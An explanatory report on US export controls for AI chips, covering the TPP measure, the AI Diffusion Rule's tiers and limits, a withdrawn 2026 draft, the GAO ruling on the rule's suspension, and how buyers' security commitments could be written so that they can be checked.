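# Tying access to AI chips to verifiable security commitments

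## How chip export controls work and what proportional access would change

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before they send certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful data-centre processors, the chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American officials decide mainly based on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who owns the buyer. Proportional access would use the same controls but give buyers more chips, with less paperwork, as their promises to keep the chips secure become firmer and easier to check. No government operates a complete system like this, though pieces of one have appeared in American rules since 2022.

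### Why governments control chips

Companies build AI models by running enormous amounts of arithmetic over data, usually on thousands of specialised chips at once. A country that cannot get those chips in quantity will find it harder to build the strongest models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes, administers and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies restricting sales to China because models trained on advanced chips could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also cites cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption and disinformation.

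*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons for controlling computing power rather than data, algorithms or finished models. First, large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Second, a government can withhold chips from a buyer. Third, computing power can be measured, and the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model gives a rough estimate of what the model can do. The power to withhold chips depends on only a small number of companies making them, and Ansari warns that the period in which this remains true is getting shorter.

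### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to keep a list of controlled goods and to forbid their export without authorisation. The controls still apply after the first sale. A company in Singapore that sells its controlled chips to a firm in another country makes a "reexport", and one that transfers them to another firm in Singapore makes an "in-country transfer". Either can need BIS's permission, as the original shipment did.

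Whether a shipment needs permission depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS uses lists of countries to assess destinations. The most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Chip rules usually name Macau alongside this group. BIS checks where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered as well as the address on the invoice, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country.

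A licence is permission for particular exports. The exporter applies, describes the goods and the parties, and waits while BIS and other agencies review the application. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets the stated conditions ship without applying. One example is BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, which let each buyer receive a limited quantity of chips per calendar year. BIS introduced it in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide access tiers but was never enforced.

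Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default outcome. In its October 2023 rule, BIS set a presumption of denial for Macau and Group D:5, and for companies headquartered there, and a presumption of approval for the other destinations that needed a licence.

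Companies are more likely to apply for an export license when refusal is not the default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. BIS expected exporters to file 100 more applications a year as a result.

### Measuring chips in total processing performance

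A rule about powerful chips needs a measure of power. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the product, which is the basic step in AI arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the "TOPS" or "teraFLOPS" figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip's TPP is the total across its processing units, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

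Weighting by bit length puts chips designed for short numbers on the same scale as chips designed for long ones. BIS gives the example of two chips, one that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. Both have a TPP of 4,800, the level at which a data-centre chip enters the most tightly controlled category whatever its size.

Nvidia's H100, a widely known AI chip, makes a convenient unit. Nvidia's specification for the SXM version lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen, which runs H100s in its own computing cluster, explains in its documentation that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the values without it are half. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts the figure without the shortcut, so the calculation runs:

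1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 teraFLOPS

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The 8-bit figure gives the same result (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832). The chip's fastest 64-bit mode, at 67 teraFLOPS, would give only 4,288, so it matters that the highest result counts.

An H100 therefore has a TPP of roughly 15,800, a little over three times the 4,800 threshold. Rules about whole shipments or data centres use aggregate TPP, which is the sum over all the chips, according to the regulation text that CustomsMobile reproduces. Dividing aggregate TPP by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s. The low-volume exception described above allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the remote access threshold in the November 2026 rule at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. For a chip with twice the TPP, these numbers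 would be half as large.

TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance, not how quickly it can fetch data from memory or how well it works with other chips, both of which affect how useful it is for AI. BIS has therefore added other measures. One is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres; it brings some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 under control. The January 2026 policy on China set ceilings on both memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second) and TPP (21,000). The H100, with a memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second, would fall below both ceilings.

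### Two routes around the controls

A barred user can get computing power by obtaining chips or by using them remotely. Diversion is the movement of chips to a place, owner or use that their export authorisation does not allow. It can happen even when the paperwork at the border is in order. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes how a buyer can redirect chips after import or a shell company can conceal who will benefit from them.

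Remote access means using a chip over a network without possessing it. A company that cannot import H100s can rent time on a cluster of them in another country, so no restricted shipment takes place. Tang and Tran call this a path of least resistance for restricted firms, because export law developed around shipped goods. Renting leaves better records than smuggling, since cloud companies already meter their customers' use to bill them. Cloud companies can also cut off a customer by closing an account, but nobody can disable a diverted chip that way.

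Firms can buy chips or rent access to them through the cloud, and restricting one route shifts demand to the other. If cloud rules tighten while chips remain obtainable, Tang and Tran expect firms to buy hardware instead, some of it through grey markets and smugglers. If more chips become legally available, renting becomes less attractive. A scheme that checked only the location of chips, or only the names of cloud customers, would leave the other route open. BIS addressed remote access in November 2026 by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that would serve D:5 customers on a large scale.

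Both routes share a weakness that Ansari identifies in export controls generally. The controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through third countries and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but they do not provide the means to do any of this.

### What proportional access would change

Proportional access aims to have the buyer do some of that checking in exchange for chips. The buyer or its government makes security commitments about the custody, protection or use of the hardware, such as keeping the chips at a named site, admitting inspectors or screening its cloud customers. The stronger these commitments are, and the better the exporting government can check them, the more chips it allows and the easier it makes them to get. At the strictest level, every shipment needs a separate licence. Access is easier for a validated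 end user (a buyer approved in advance) and easiest under a licence exception.

A buyer's security commitments need to be both strong and verifiable, and one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a promise never to give a barred company access to the chips is strong, but it gives little assurance if nobody can see who logs in. Reporting every chip's serial number once a month is a more modest commitment that an inspector can check in an afternoon.

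Suppose two data-centre operators in the same country each want 5,000 H100s, about 79 million TPP. The first only signs a pledge not to resell them. The second signs the same pledge, but also reports where each chip is, accepts inspections at short notice and opens its customer records to an outside auditor. Under proportional access, the first might receive a few hundred chips and have to apply again for more, while the second might receive the whole order and a clear way to qualify for more.

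A flat ban would deny chips to both operators. It is the easiest policy to run, since a customs officer needs to know only the chip and the destination, but it gives neither operator a reason to spend money on security. Proportional access makes sense where the exporting government fears leakage or misuse. A ban may still be right for some buyers, because locks and audits don't help if the government doesn't want the buyer to have the computing power at all. Tang and Tran find that the United States has not settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or shape the conditions under which it develops. Until it does, nobody can say which Chinese buyers, if any, a proportional scheme should admit.

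Case-by-case licensing lets officials take the second operator's offer into account, but no published schedule links security commitments to chip quantities, so the operator cannot know beforehand how many chips it would get for accepting an auditor. The January 2026 policy on China comes closer than most to linking the two. BIS requires the exporter to certify that the recipient screens its customers rigorously, and the application has to list the recipient's physical security measures. However, these are conditions for getting a license and do not determine the quantity. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, no matter how much a Chinese buyer improves its security.

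Tiers based on nationality alone would treat the two operators identically because they share a country. Such tiers are practical because officials can establish where a company has its headquarters far more easily than they can judge its security. The United States once sorted computer exports this way. In a rule on high-performance computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) moved Bulgaria from "Computer Tier 3" to "Computer Tier 1", a change that applied to the whole country regardless of how careful individual buyers were. The AI Diffusion Rule combined country tiers with conditions on individual buyers, which makes it the closest to a full design for proportional access.

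The exporting government has to do more under proportional access than under any of these. If its checks are poor, the largest allocations will go to the buyers with the best paperwork. Delivered chips are hard to get back, so the government must rely mainly on the threat of cutting off future supply to keep buyers honest. Ansari also finds that several of the most promising technical checks, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, still need years of research and development. Tang and Tran argue that each added layer of monitoring can also push China towards its own chips, shortening the time American suppliers have influence there. They were writing about a rival, but a wealthy friendly government might respond the same way.

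### Dates from October 2022 to November 2026

Recent US documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" for what others call "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change comes from Executive Order 14434, and BIS adopted it in the November 2026 rule. In these documents, an "SI chip" is an advanced AI chip, and the term does not imply superhuman intelligence.

- 7 October 2022: BIS introduces controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
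- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes the rule that sets the TPP thresholds above and extends the licence requirement to more countries.
- 5 December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) adjusts the chip controls.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 16 January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds checks for companies that manufacture and package chips.
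- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and will replace it, as Morrison Foerster recount.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).
- 15 January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of H200-class exports to China and Macau.
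- 19 November 2026: BIS brings remote access under control, requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

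## Setting the tiers and the quantities

A government that rations chips according to trust has to decide what to sort into tiers, how many chips each tier of buyer may have, how to count them and how a buyer moves up. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 specified all of this in figures, and the Commerce Department drafted a different set of tiers early in 2026. BIS never enforced the rule or issued the draft, so nobody knows how buyers would have behaved under either, but their terms and arithmetic show some of their weak points.

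### Country, company or facility

Sorting by country takes the least work, but it treats careful and careless buyers in the same country alike. Sorting by company lets a careful buyer earn better terms than others in its country, but someone has to investigate each applicant. Sorting by facility tracks risk most closely, because guards, locks and network defences are specific to each building, and one operator can run both a secure site and an insecure one. It also takes the most work, and approving a building does little to secure chips that are later moved out of it.

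Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer's default terms depended on its country, a company could apply for better terms, and approvals for the largest quantities were tied to data centres whose addresses BIS would have on file. Few buyers would have needed the expensive investigation. A company ordering 500 chips, for example, would only have had to be based outside the barred countries and sign a form.

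### The Diffusion Rule's groups and quantities

The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 allies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulation published at 90 FR 4544, lists the allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company with its headquarters and data centre inside the group could receive any number of chips under a licence exception. It signed one certificate promising that, without BIS's permission, it would not pass the chips to anyone based outside the group or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

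Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5 were at the other extreme, along with companies based there. Officials would review their licence applications under a presumption of denial. The remaining countries formed a middle group, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts at about 120 countries.

The table gives the main routes to chips outside the barred group. The H100 figures divide the rule's TPP limits by 15,800.

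| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s | What BIS would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied exception | Companies based and operating in the US or the 18 allies | None | None | Nothing |
| Low-volume exception | Any buyer outside the barred group | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Deliveries to one ultimate parent in a calendar year |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in a middle-group country | 790 million per country | 50,000 | Everything licensed to the country from 2025 to 2027 |
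| Ordinary licence, after government assurances | The same | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | The same |
| National validated end user | An approved company, in one country | 633 million, rising to 5.064 billion | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | The company's installed total in that country |
| Universal validated end user | Approved companies based in the US or the 18 allies | 25% of the company's own total outside the group, 7% in any one country there | Varies | Share of the company's AI computing power |

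The divisions for the three main limits are:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 320,500

A national validated end user's ceiling would have risen from about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. It would have grown by about 20,000 a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that. These chips would not have counted against the country's limit of 50,000.

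Universal status suited the large American cloud companies, since a single approval would let them build almost anywhere outside the barred group. An American company with this status had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could place at most 25 percent outside the allied group and at most 7 percent in any one country there, so it would need sites in at least four of those countries to use the full 25 percent. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the limits would be 250,000 outside the allied group and 70,000 in any one country there.

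### What a limit counts

A limit on the size of each order is the easiest kind to enforce, but buyers can also defeat it most easily, by ordering again. The Diffusion Rule did not rely on one, but it did require licence applicants to attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it. Licences for these chips would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Both provisions would make it harder for a company to reserve a large part of its country's allowance without using it.

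An annual limit slows a buyer's accumulation of chips but doesn't cap the total. A company could receive 1,700 H100s in December under the low-volume exception and another 1,700 in January, and keep them all. From 2025 through 2027, it could accumulate about 5,100 without applying for a licence.

Installed totals are closest to what the exporting government cares about, since a company trains models on the chips it has, regardless of when it bought them. They are harder to administer, because chips break and get sold. Under the AGORA text, chips that a national validated end user lost, damaged, moved or resold stopped counting towards its ceiling. This is fair to an operator whose hardware fails, but it would also let an operator that lost 5,000 chips to smugglers order 5,000 more, unless BIS questioned the twice-yearly report that listed the loss.

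The country allowance mixed the two methods. The regulation described it as an installed base, but BIS would calculate it by adding up the licences it had issued since the start of 2025. Chips that arrived earlier did not count towards the allowance, and the regulation had no provision for restoring quota to a country when its chips wore out.

### From 1,000 chips to 100,000

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule on schedule. Amberline, an invented cloud company, has its headquarters and data centres in Poland, which was in the middle group.

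In June 2025 Amberline orders 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP. The order fits within the low-volume exception, so nobody applies for a licence. Amberline certifies that it is still under its annual limit and will not pass the chips to prohibited users. The seller notifies BIS before shipping, because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and submits the certificate within 30 days of shipping. Amberline could buy about 700 more that year, but it waits until January 2026, when the count resets, and buys 1,700. It now has 2,700 chips, and BIS has never examined its security.

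Later in 2026, Amberline wants another 10,000 chips. That is far beyond the exception, so the seller applies for a licence. Officials start from a presumption of approval as long as Poland has allowance left, and the order would use a fifth of the country's total allowance. If other buyers in Poland have already taken 45,000 chips, only half of Amberline's order fits. Once the allowance is used up, BIS's policy is to deny licences. Amberline's own conduct does not affect which policy applies to its order.

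If Amberline gets all 10,000, it will have 12,700. To build up to 100,000, it would need 87,300 more, but Poland's basic allowance has at most 40,000 left. If Poland gives the United States the assurances that double the allowance, 90,000 would remain, and Amberline would have to take nearly all of them. Its realistic option is to become a national validated end user.

This is the first point at which BIS would look closely at the company itself. Amberline has to certify that it meets a long list of requirements for physical, network and personnel security, disclose its ties to barred countries and supply a list of its customers. Approval also depends on its government. Under one passage of the regulation, a company from the middle group is eligible only if its government has an arrangement with the United States; under another, Washington "may" seek such assurances before approving it. Once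 approved, Amberline has plenty of room to expand. Its ceiling in the last quarter of 2026 is about 270,000 H100s, and the 12,700 chips it already has appear to count towards that, since the ceiling applies to the installed total. If Amberline then wants to build in the Czech Republic, it needs a second authorisation, with its own ceiling of the same size.

A German company making the same purchases would have signed the allied certificate once, and the seller would have sent it to BIS if the company was to receive 16,000 chips or more. The company would have faced no security review. Access under the Diffusion Rule therefore depended on nationality for allied companies and was proportional to security only within the middle group, mainly for companies large enough to seek validated status.

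Under the regulation, a company in the middle group could seek approval to get more chips, or its government could give assurances. Government assurances could at most double the limit. The regulation set no test that a country could pass to join the top group of 18.

### The March 2026 draft

The Trump administration stopped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement, which Commerce officials drafted early the next year. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft regulations under which companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. The draft applied the same requirement to allies and the middle group, and varied the conditions by quantity.

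According to press reports, the lowest tier would cover up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are newer and much faster than the H100, and buyers would get a simple review. TrendForce, a market research firm that summarised Reuters' account of the document, adds that even these small shipments could need a licence. To qualify for an exemption, the chipmaker would have to monitor the chips after export, and the buyer would have to run software that prevents them from being linked into a large cluster. A foreign company seeking up to 100,000 chips might need its government to give assurances to Washington. Installations approaching 200,000 chips could face visits from US export-control officials. For larger installations, the two governments would negotiate terms that include matching investment in the United States.

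The Reuters article *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that other agencies had received the draft for comment in late February. About two weeks later, on 13 March, a government website showed that it had been withdrawn, without giving a reason. An administration official told Bloomberg Government that it had only been a draft and that discussions about it were preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

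### Thresholds and split orders

Buyers near the edge of any tier will adjust their orders to stay on the side with lighter requirements, so the size of the change at the edge matters. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer that exceeded 1,700 H100s a year had to file a licence application with a presumption of approval instead of a signed form, which is a tolerable step. Once the buyer's country reached 50,000 chips, the policy changed from approval to denial. A Polish company that wanted 3,000 more chips after that point could wait for the next calendar year's 1,700, hope for an agreement between governments, or meet a security standard written for much larger data centres. The rule had no intermediate standard for a small operator willing to accept an audit.

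The draft also had a large jump in requirements near the bottom, if the reports are right. A company wanting 1,500 chips might have had to wait for its government to negotiate assurances, while one wanting 900 needed only a brief review. A government could soften such jumps by applying stricter conditions only to the chips above a threshold, just as a higher income tax rate applies only to the income above a threshold. It could also phase the conditions in over a range. The quarterly increases for national validated end users were somewhat gradual in this way, but they followed a fixed schedule regardless of how well the company had kept its promises.

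BIS had anticipated the simplest forms of order splitting. The low-volume limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a group could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries, and it covered deliveries from all sellers together. But the count depended on the buyer's own certificate, and a seller cannot see what its competitors have shipped. One person controlling ten companies with different owners on paper could have collected 17,000 H100s a year. These would not have counted toward the country allowance, which covered only licensed chips. Advance notice was also easy to avoid, since nine shipments of fewer than 200 chips each would deliver a full year's allowance without triggering it. BIS would still receive certificates afterwards and could add them up if it had the staff.

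The draft's ban on linking chips addressed the same problem differently. A buyer that split an order for 10,000 chips into ten lots of 1,000 would have ten small clusters that could not work as one, so splitting the order would be much less useful for training a large model. This works only if the buyer cannot remove the software that enforces the ban. As TrendForce relayed the draft, its tiers also used different measures. The bottom tier referred to shipments, the next to what a company was seeking, and the third to installations. Unless the final text had settled on one measure, a company could have stayed in a low tier by choosing how to describe its purchase.

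### Faster chips

A limit in TPP buys fewer chips as each chip gets faster. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a US tariff measure that covers two bands of chips, with Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as the White House's examples. The upper band runs from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP. At 21,000 TPP per chip, the Diffusion Rule's limits become:

26,900,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 1,280 chips a year for a small buyer

790,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 37,600 chips for a country

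With a chip four times as powerful as the H100, the limits would fall to about 425 and 12,500 chips. The total computing power would be the same, so the rule would be working as written. But the amount of computing power that a hospital or a university considers modest goes up every year. A limit that did not affect small buyers in 2025 would start to affect them by 2027, and BIS would spend more of its time on unimportant orders.

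Counting chips has the opposite fault. If a rule allows 1,000 chips of any model, each new generation raises the computing power a buyer can get with the least scrutiny. Using the GB300 as the unit avoids this only if officials convert later chips into GB300 equivalents, which amounts to measuring in TPP.

The Diffusion Rule handled growth inconsistently. The ceiling for a national validated end user rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country allowance did not rise. BIS was to review later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The percentage limits on universal companies needed no revision because they grew with the companies' own holdings, but this meant that a company that doubled its computing power at home could double what it placed abroad without improving its security. A published formula for raising the absolute limits each year would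 spare buyers from guessing, although the government would have to choose what to tie it to, such as the size of the largest training runs or the typical size of a commercial data centre.

### Allies in the middle group

The 18 excluded Switzerland, as well as Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union. Trucking controlled chips from Berlin to Warsaw would have been a reexport that needed authorisation, even though goods otherwise move freely within the EU's single market.

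A middle-group ally could have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s, so long as foreign companies owned most of them. In Poland, for example, American companies with universal status could each have placed up to 7 percent of their computing power. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* calls the rule's main licence exception nationality-based, and the validated end user scheme also favoured companies by nationality. A government therefore had to reach an agreement with Washington first if it wanted its own companies to own the hardware, rather than just to have computing power in its territory.

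Keeping the list short was reasonable because each country on it received unlimited chips without a security review, so one careless member could undermine the scheme for everyone. But that risk is a reason not to give any country unlimited access. If the allied exception had required even a light security standard, BIS could have admitted more countries at less risk. The 2026 draft avoided ranking allies by requiring permission for all of them, but this added paperwork for buyers in London and Tokyo who would have needed none under the Diffusion Rule.

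### The case for the rule and the reasons for dropping it

BIS justified the rule in its preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. Besides the dangers that BIS cites in its other chip rules, officials feared that increasingly capable models would help people without specialist training build weapons of mass destruction. They also expected large benefits in health care, education and food supply where validated organisations used the technology under secure conditions. BIS chose to let chips spread under conditions because a ban would have sacrificed these benefits and an open market would have ignored the dangers. It gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply.

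The strongest point in the rule's favour is that it published a schedule of quantities, which case-by-case licensing lacks. Its worldwide licence requirement also covered third countries that had been convenient places to buy chips for someone else. Most buyers around the world would have used only the low-volume exception.

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the company argued that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American technological leadership, and it welcomed the end of the rule as an opportunity to create jobs and reduce the trade deficit. Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, which would have capped sales of its chips, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. Other technology companies told a Senate committee that same month that it was important for the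 world to use American AI. If capped buyers had turned to Chinese suppliers, the United States would have lost both the sales and any say over how those buyers used their chips.

The new administration shared this view. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts that BIS considered the rule too complex and too bureaucratic. The text largely supports that criticism. The notice ran to 41 pages of the Federal Register and more than 48,000 words, and buyers had to understand several ways of counting chips to know how the rule applied to them. It is harder to assess whether the rule would have damaged American industry or kept chips out of the wrong hands, because BIS stopped it two days before companies had to comply.

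### Suspension by press release

BIS ended the rule in practice with a press release. In the webpage version, dated 13 May 2025, it wrote that the department had "announced" a rescission, while in a PDF dated the day before it used "initiated". In both, BIS said that enforcement staff had instructions not to enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months after the compliance date. If Amberline had bought 20,000 H100s without a licence in that time, the sale would have violated the rule, but BIS was not enforcing it.

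Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, whether an agency could do this without telling Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, before a new rule takes effect, the agency must submit it to both houses and the head of GAO. Congress then has a limited time to reject the rule using special procedures. GAO therefore had to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.

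Commerce gave two reasons why it did not. The first was that the press release was not a final action, because it only opened a process that would end in a formal rescission. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the decision of 12 May 2026, accepted only part of this argument. It agreed that the planned rescission was not final, but found that the instruction not to enforce was final because Commerce had issued it without a draft or a request for comments.

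Commerce's second reason was that agencies have always had discretion over enforcement. It cited two earlier GAO decisions, on a Justice Department policy of prosecuting all illegal border crossings and on the end of a programme that sent migrants to Mexico to await their hearings. GAO replied that neither action had changed the underlying legal rights and duties of the people affected, whereas Commerce had set aside, for everyone, every licence, report and exception that the Diffusion Rule created. GAO also cited Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", an effect that an internal staffing decision would be unlikely to have. GAO concluded that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it.

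Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. The decision did not make BIS enforce anything, but Pillsbury advised companies that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that no valid action had excused them from complying.

The informal method also created doubt about controls that the administration wanted to keep. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it revised an older control on sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries so that it named only a less powerful class of chips, because the new worldwide requirement covered the most powerful ones. Once the worldwide requirement was suspended, a literal reader could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Germany needed no licence for the most powerful chips. There was no gap if the suspension had also revived the older control, but a press release could not settle whether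 it had. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that such sales needed a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a loophole.

Chip factories raised a similar problem. After the Chinese company Huawei used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, BIS required factories to presume that advanced chips need an export licence unless the factory completes certain checks on the customer. The presumption has force only where a licence requirement exists. In a July 2026 letter quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Warren argued that suspending the worldwide requirement had removed the basis for the presumption, so factories could again supply unvetted intermediaries in third countries. The letter does not establish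 how many chips were supplied this way.

In the summer of 2026 officials were working on a narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a "cut-down" diffusion rule. It became the November 2026 rule, which BIS (2026) announced, unusually, had been directed and written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule formally removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country allowances and the accompanying control on AI models. Morrison Foerster note that two parts of the Diffusion Rule survive: an exception for companies that manufacture the chips, and the worldwide reach of American controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

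Under the new rule, whether a buyer needs a licence depends mainly on the destination and on whom the data centre serves. Licence requirements apply again to the country groups that had them before 2025, and now also to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies whose suppliers report the shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add more countries if the Commerce Secretary designates them. The rule has no schedule of increasing quantities for which buyers can qualify. Amberline, in Poland, could now order 100,000 H100s without a licence, provided it did not supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China or the other D:5 countries. Securing the chips well would not give it any additional access.

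## Writing commitments that can be checked

Whether anyone can check a buyer's commitment depends largely on its wording. A checkable commitment names the chips or people it covers, sets a standard, and specifies what evidence the buyer must produce and who will examine it. Nobody can test a promise like "we will protect the chips", because the two sides may disagree about what counts as protection and an inspector would not know which records to ask for.

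### What a buyer can promise

The most basic commitment is custody, which means the buyer keeps the chips at a named address and does not move or resell them without permission. Physical security covers the guards, doors and alarms around them. Cybersecurity matters as much, since an intruder who takes over a data centre's management software can use the chips without entering the building. Staff vetting is meant to address the risk from employees who could get past both kinds of protection.

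A buyer can also promise to protect the AI models stored on its machines. The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware, so a model can be stolen even if no chips leave the data centre. Customer screening covers the people who rent the chips over a network.

Record-keeping and consent to inspection let outsiders check a buyer's other commitments, though they don't protect anything by themselves. An exporting government needs both from every buyer, or it has to take the other commitments on trust.

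The company that signs may not control everything it promises. One firm can own the building, another employ the guards, a third own the chips and a fourth run them. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS made the owner of the chips responsible for applying for approval. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own approval, and BIS could demand written assurances from the other companies involved.

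Commitments can also cover conduct that the law does not restrict. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing power over a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a data centre had promised BIS, as a condition of getting its chips, not to rent them to Chinese customers, then renting to those customers before November 2026 would have broken its terms even though the regulations did not restrict this.

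### The Data Center Validated End User programme

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved some buyers in China and India in advance, mostly chip factories and equipment makers. On 2 October 2024 it extended advance approval to data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries in Group D:5. Either the data centre or a prospective supplier could apply. An approval covered chips and most other controlled equipment that the data centre needed. A data centre that was refused could still seek ordinary licences.

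In the application, the company disclosed its owners, its subsidiaries and its dealings with governments, armed forces and firms on American blacklists. It stated what equipment it wanted, why the data centre needed it and the street address where it would go. It also described its guards and access rules, its network and service providers, how it vetted staff and how it would handle a security incident. It had to estimate how much computing power each intended use required, which would let officials spot an order too large for its stated purpose. The company also named its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it.

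Someone with authority to bind the company then signed a statement that the company would follow the programme's rules and let American officials in to check. In the preamble to the rule, BIS also told interested companies that their national governments would need to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about safe and secure use.

Most of these items were descriptions, and BIS set few minimum standards. BIS wrote in the preamble that the cybersecurity plan should cover compliance with the relevant standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but the regulation itself required only a "cybersecurity plan". The regulation was stricter than the preamble on suppliers. The preamble covered only prohibited technology and vendors, while the regulation required a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. Read literally, that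 requirement would be hard for almost any data centre to meet, because so many cables, fans and power supplies come from China.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed each application and could ask for a site visit before deciding. If the committee approved an application, BIS sent a letter with conditions suited to that buyer's risks, such as barring people who worked for blacklisted companies from the site or limiting how much computing power the data centre supplied to countries of concern. The public list of approved buyers showed names, addresses and permitted goods but not these conditions, so other companies could not learn from it what level of security had been enough.

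Under one clause, BIS treated everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact, and the company had to report any material change promptly. If a company wrote that guards patrolled its data centre all night and later ended the patrols at 10 p.m., it would have to tell BIS or be in breach.

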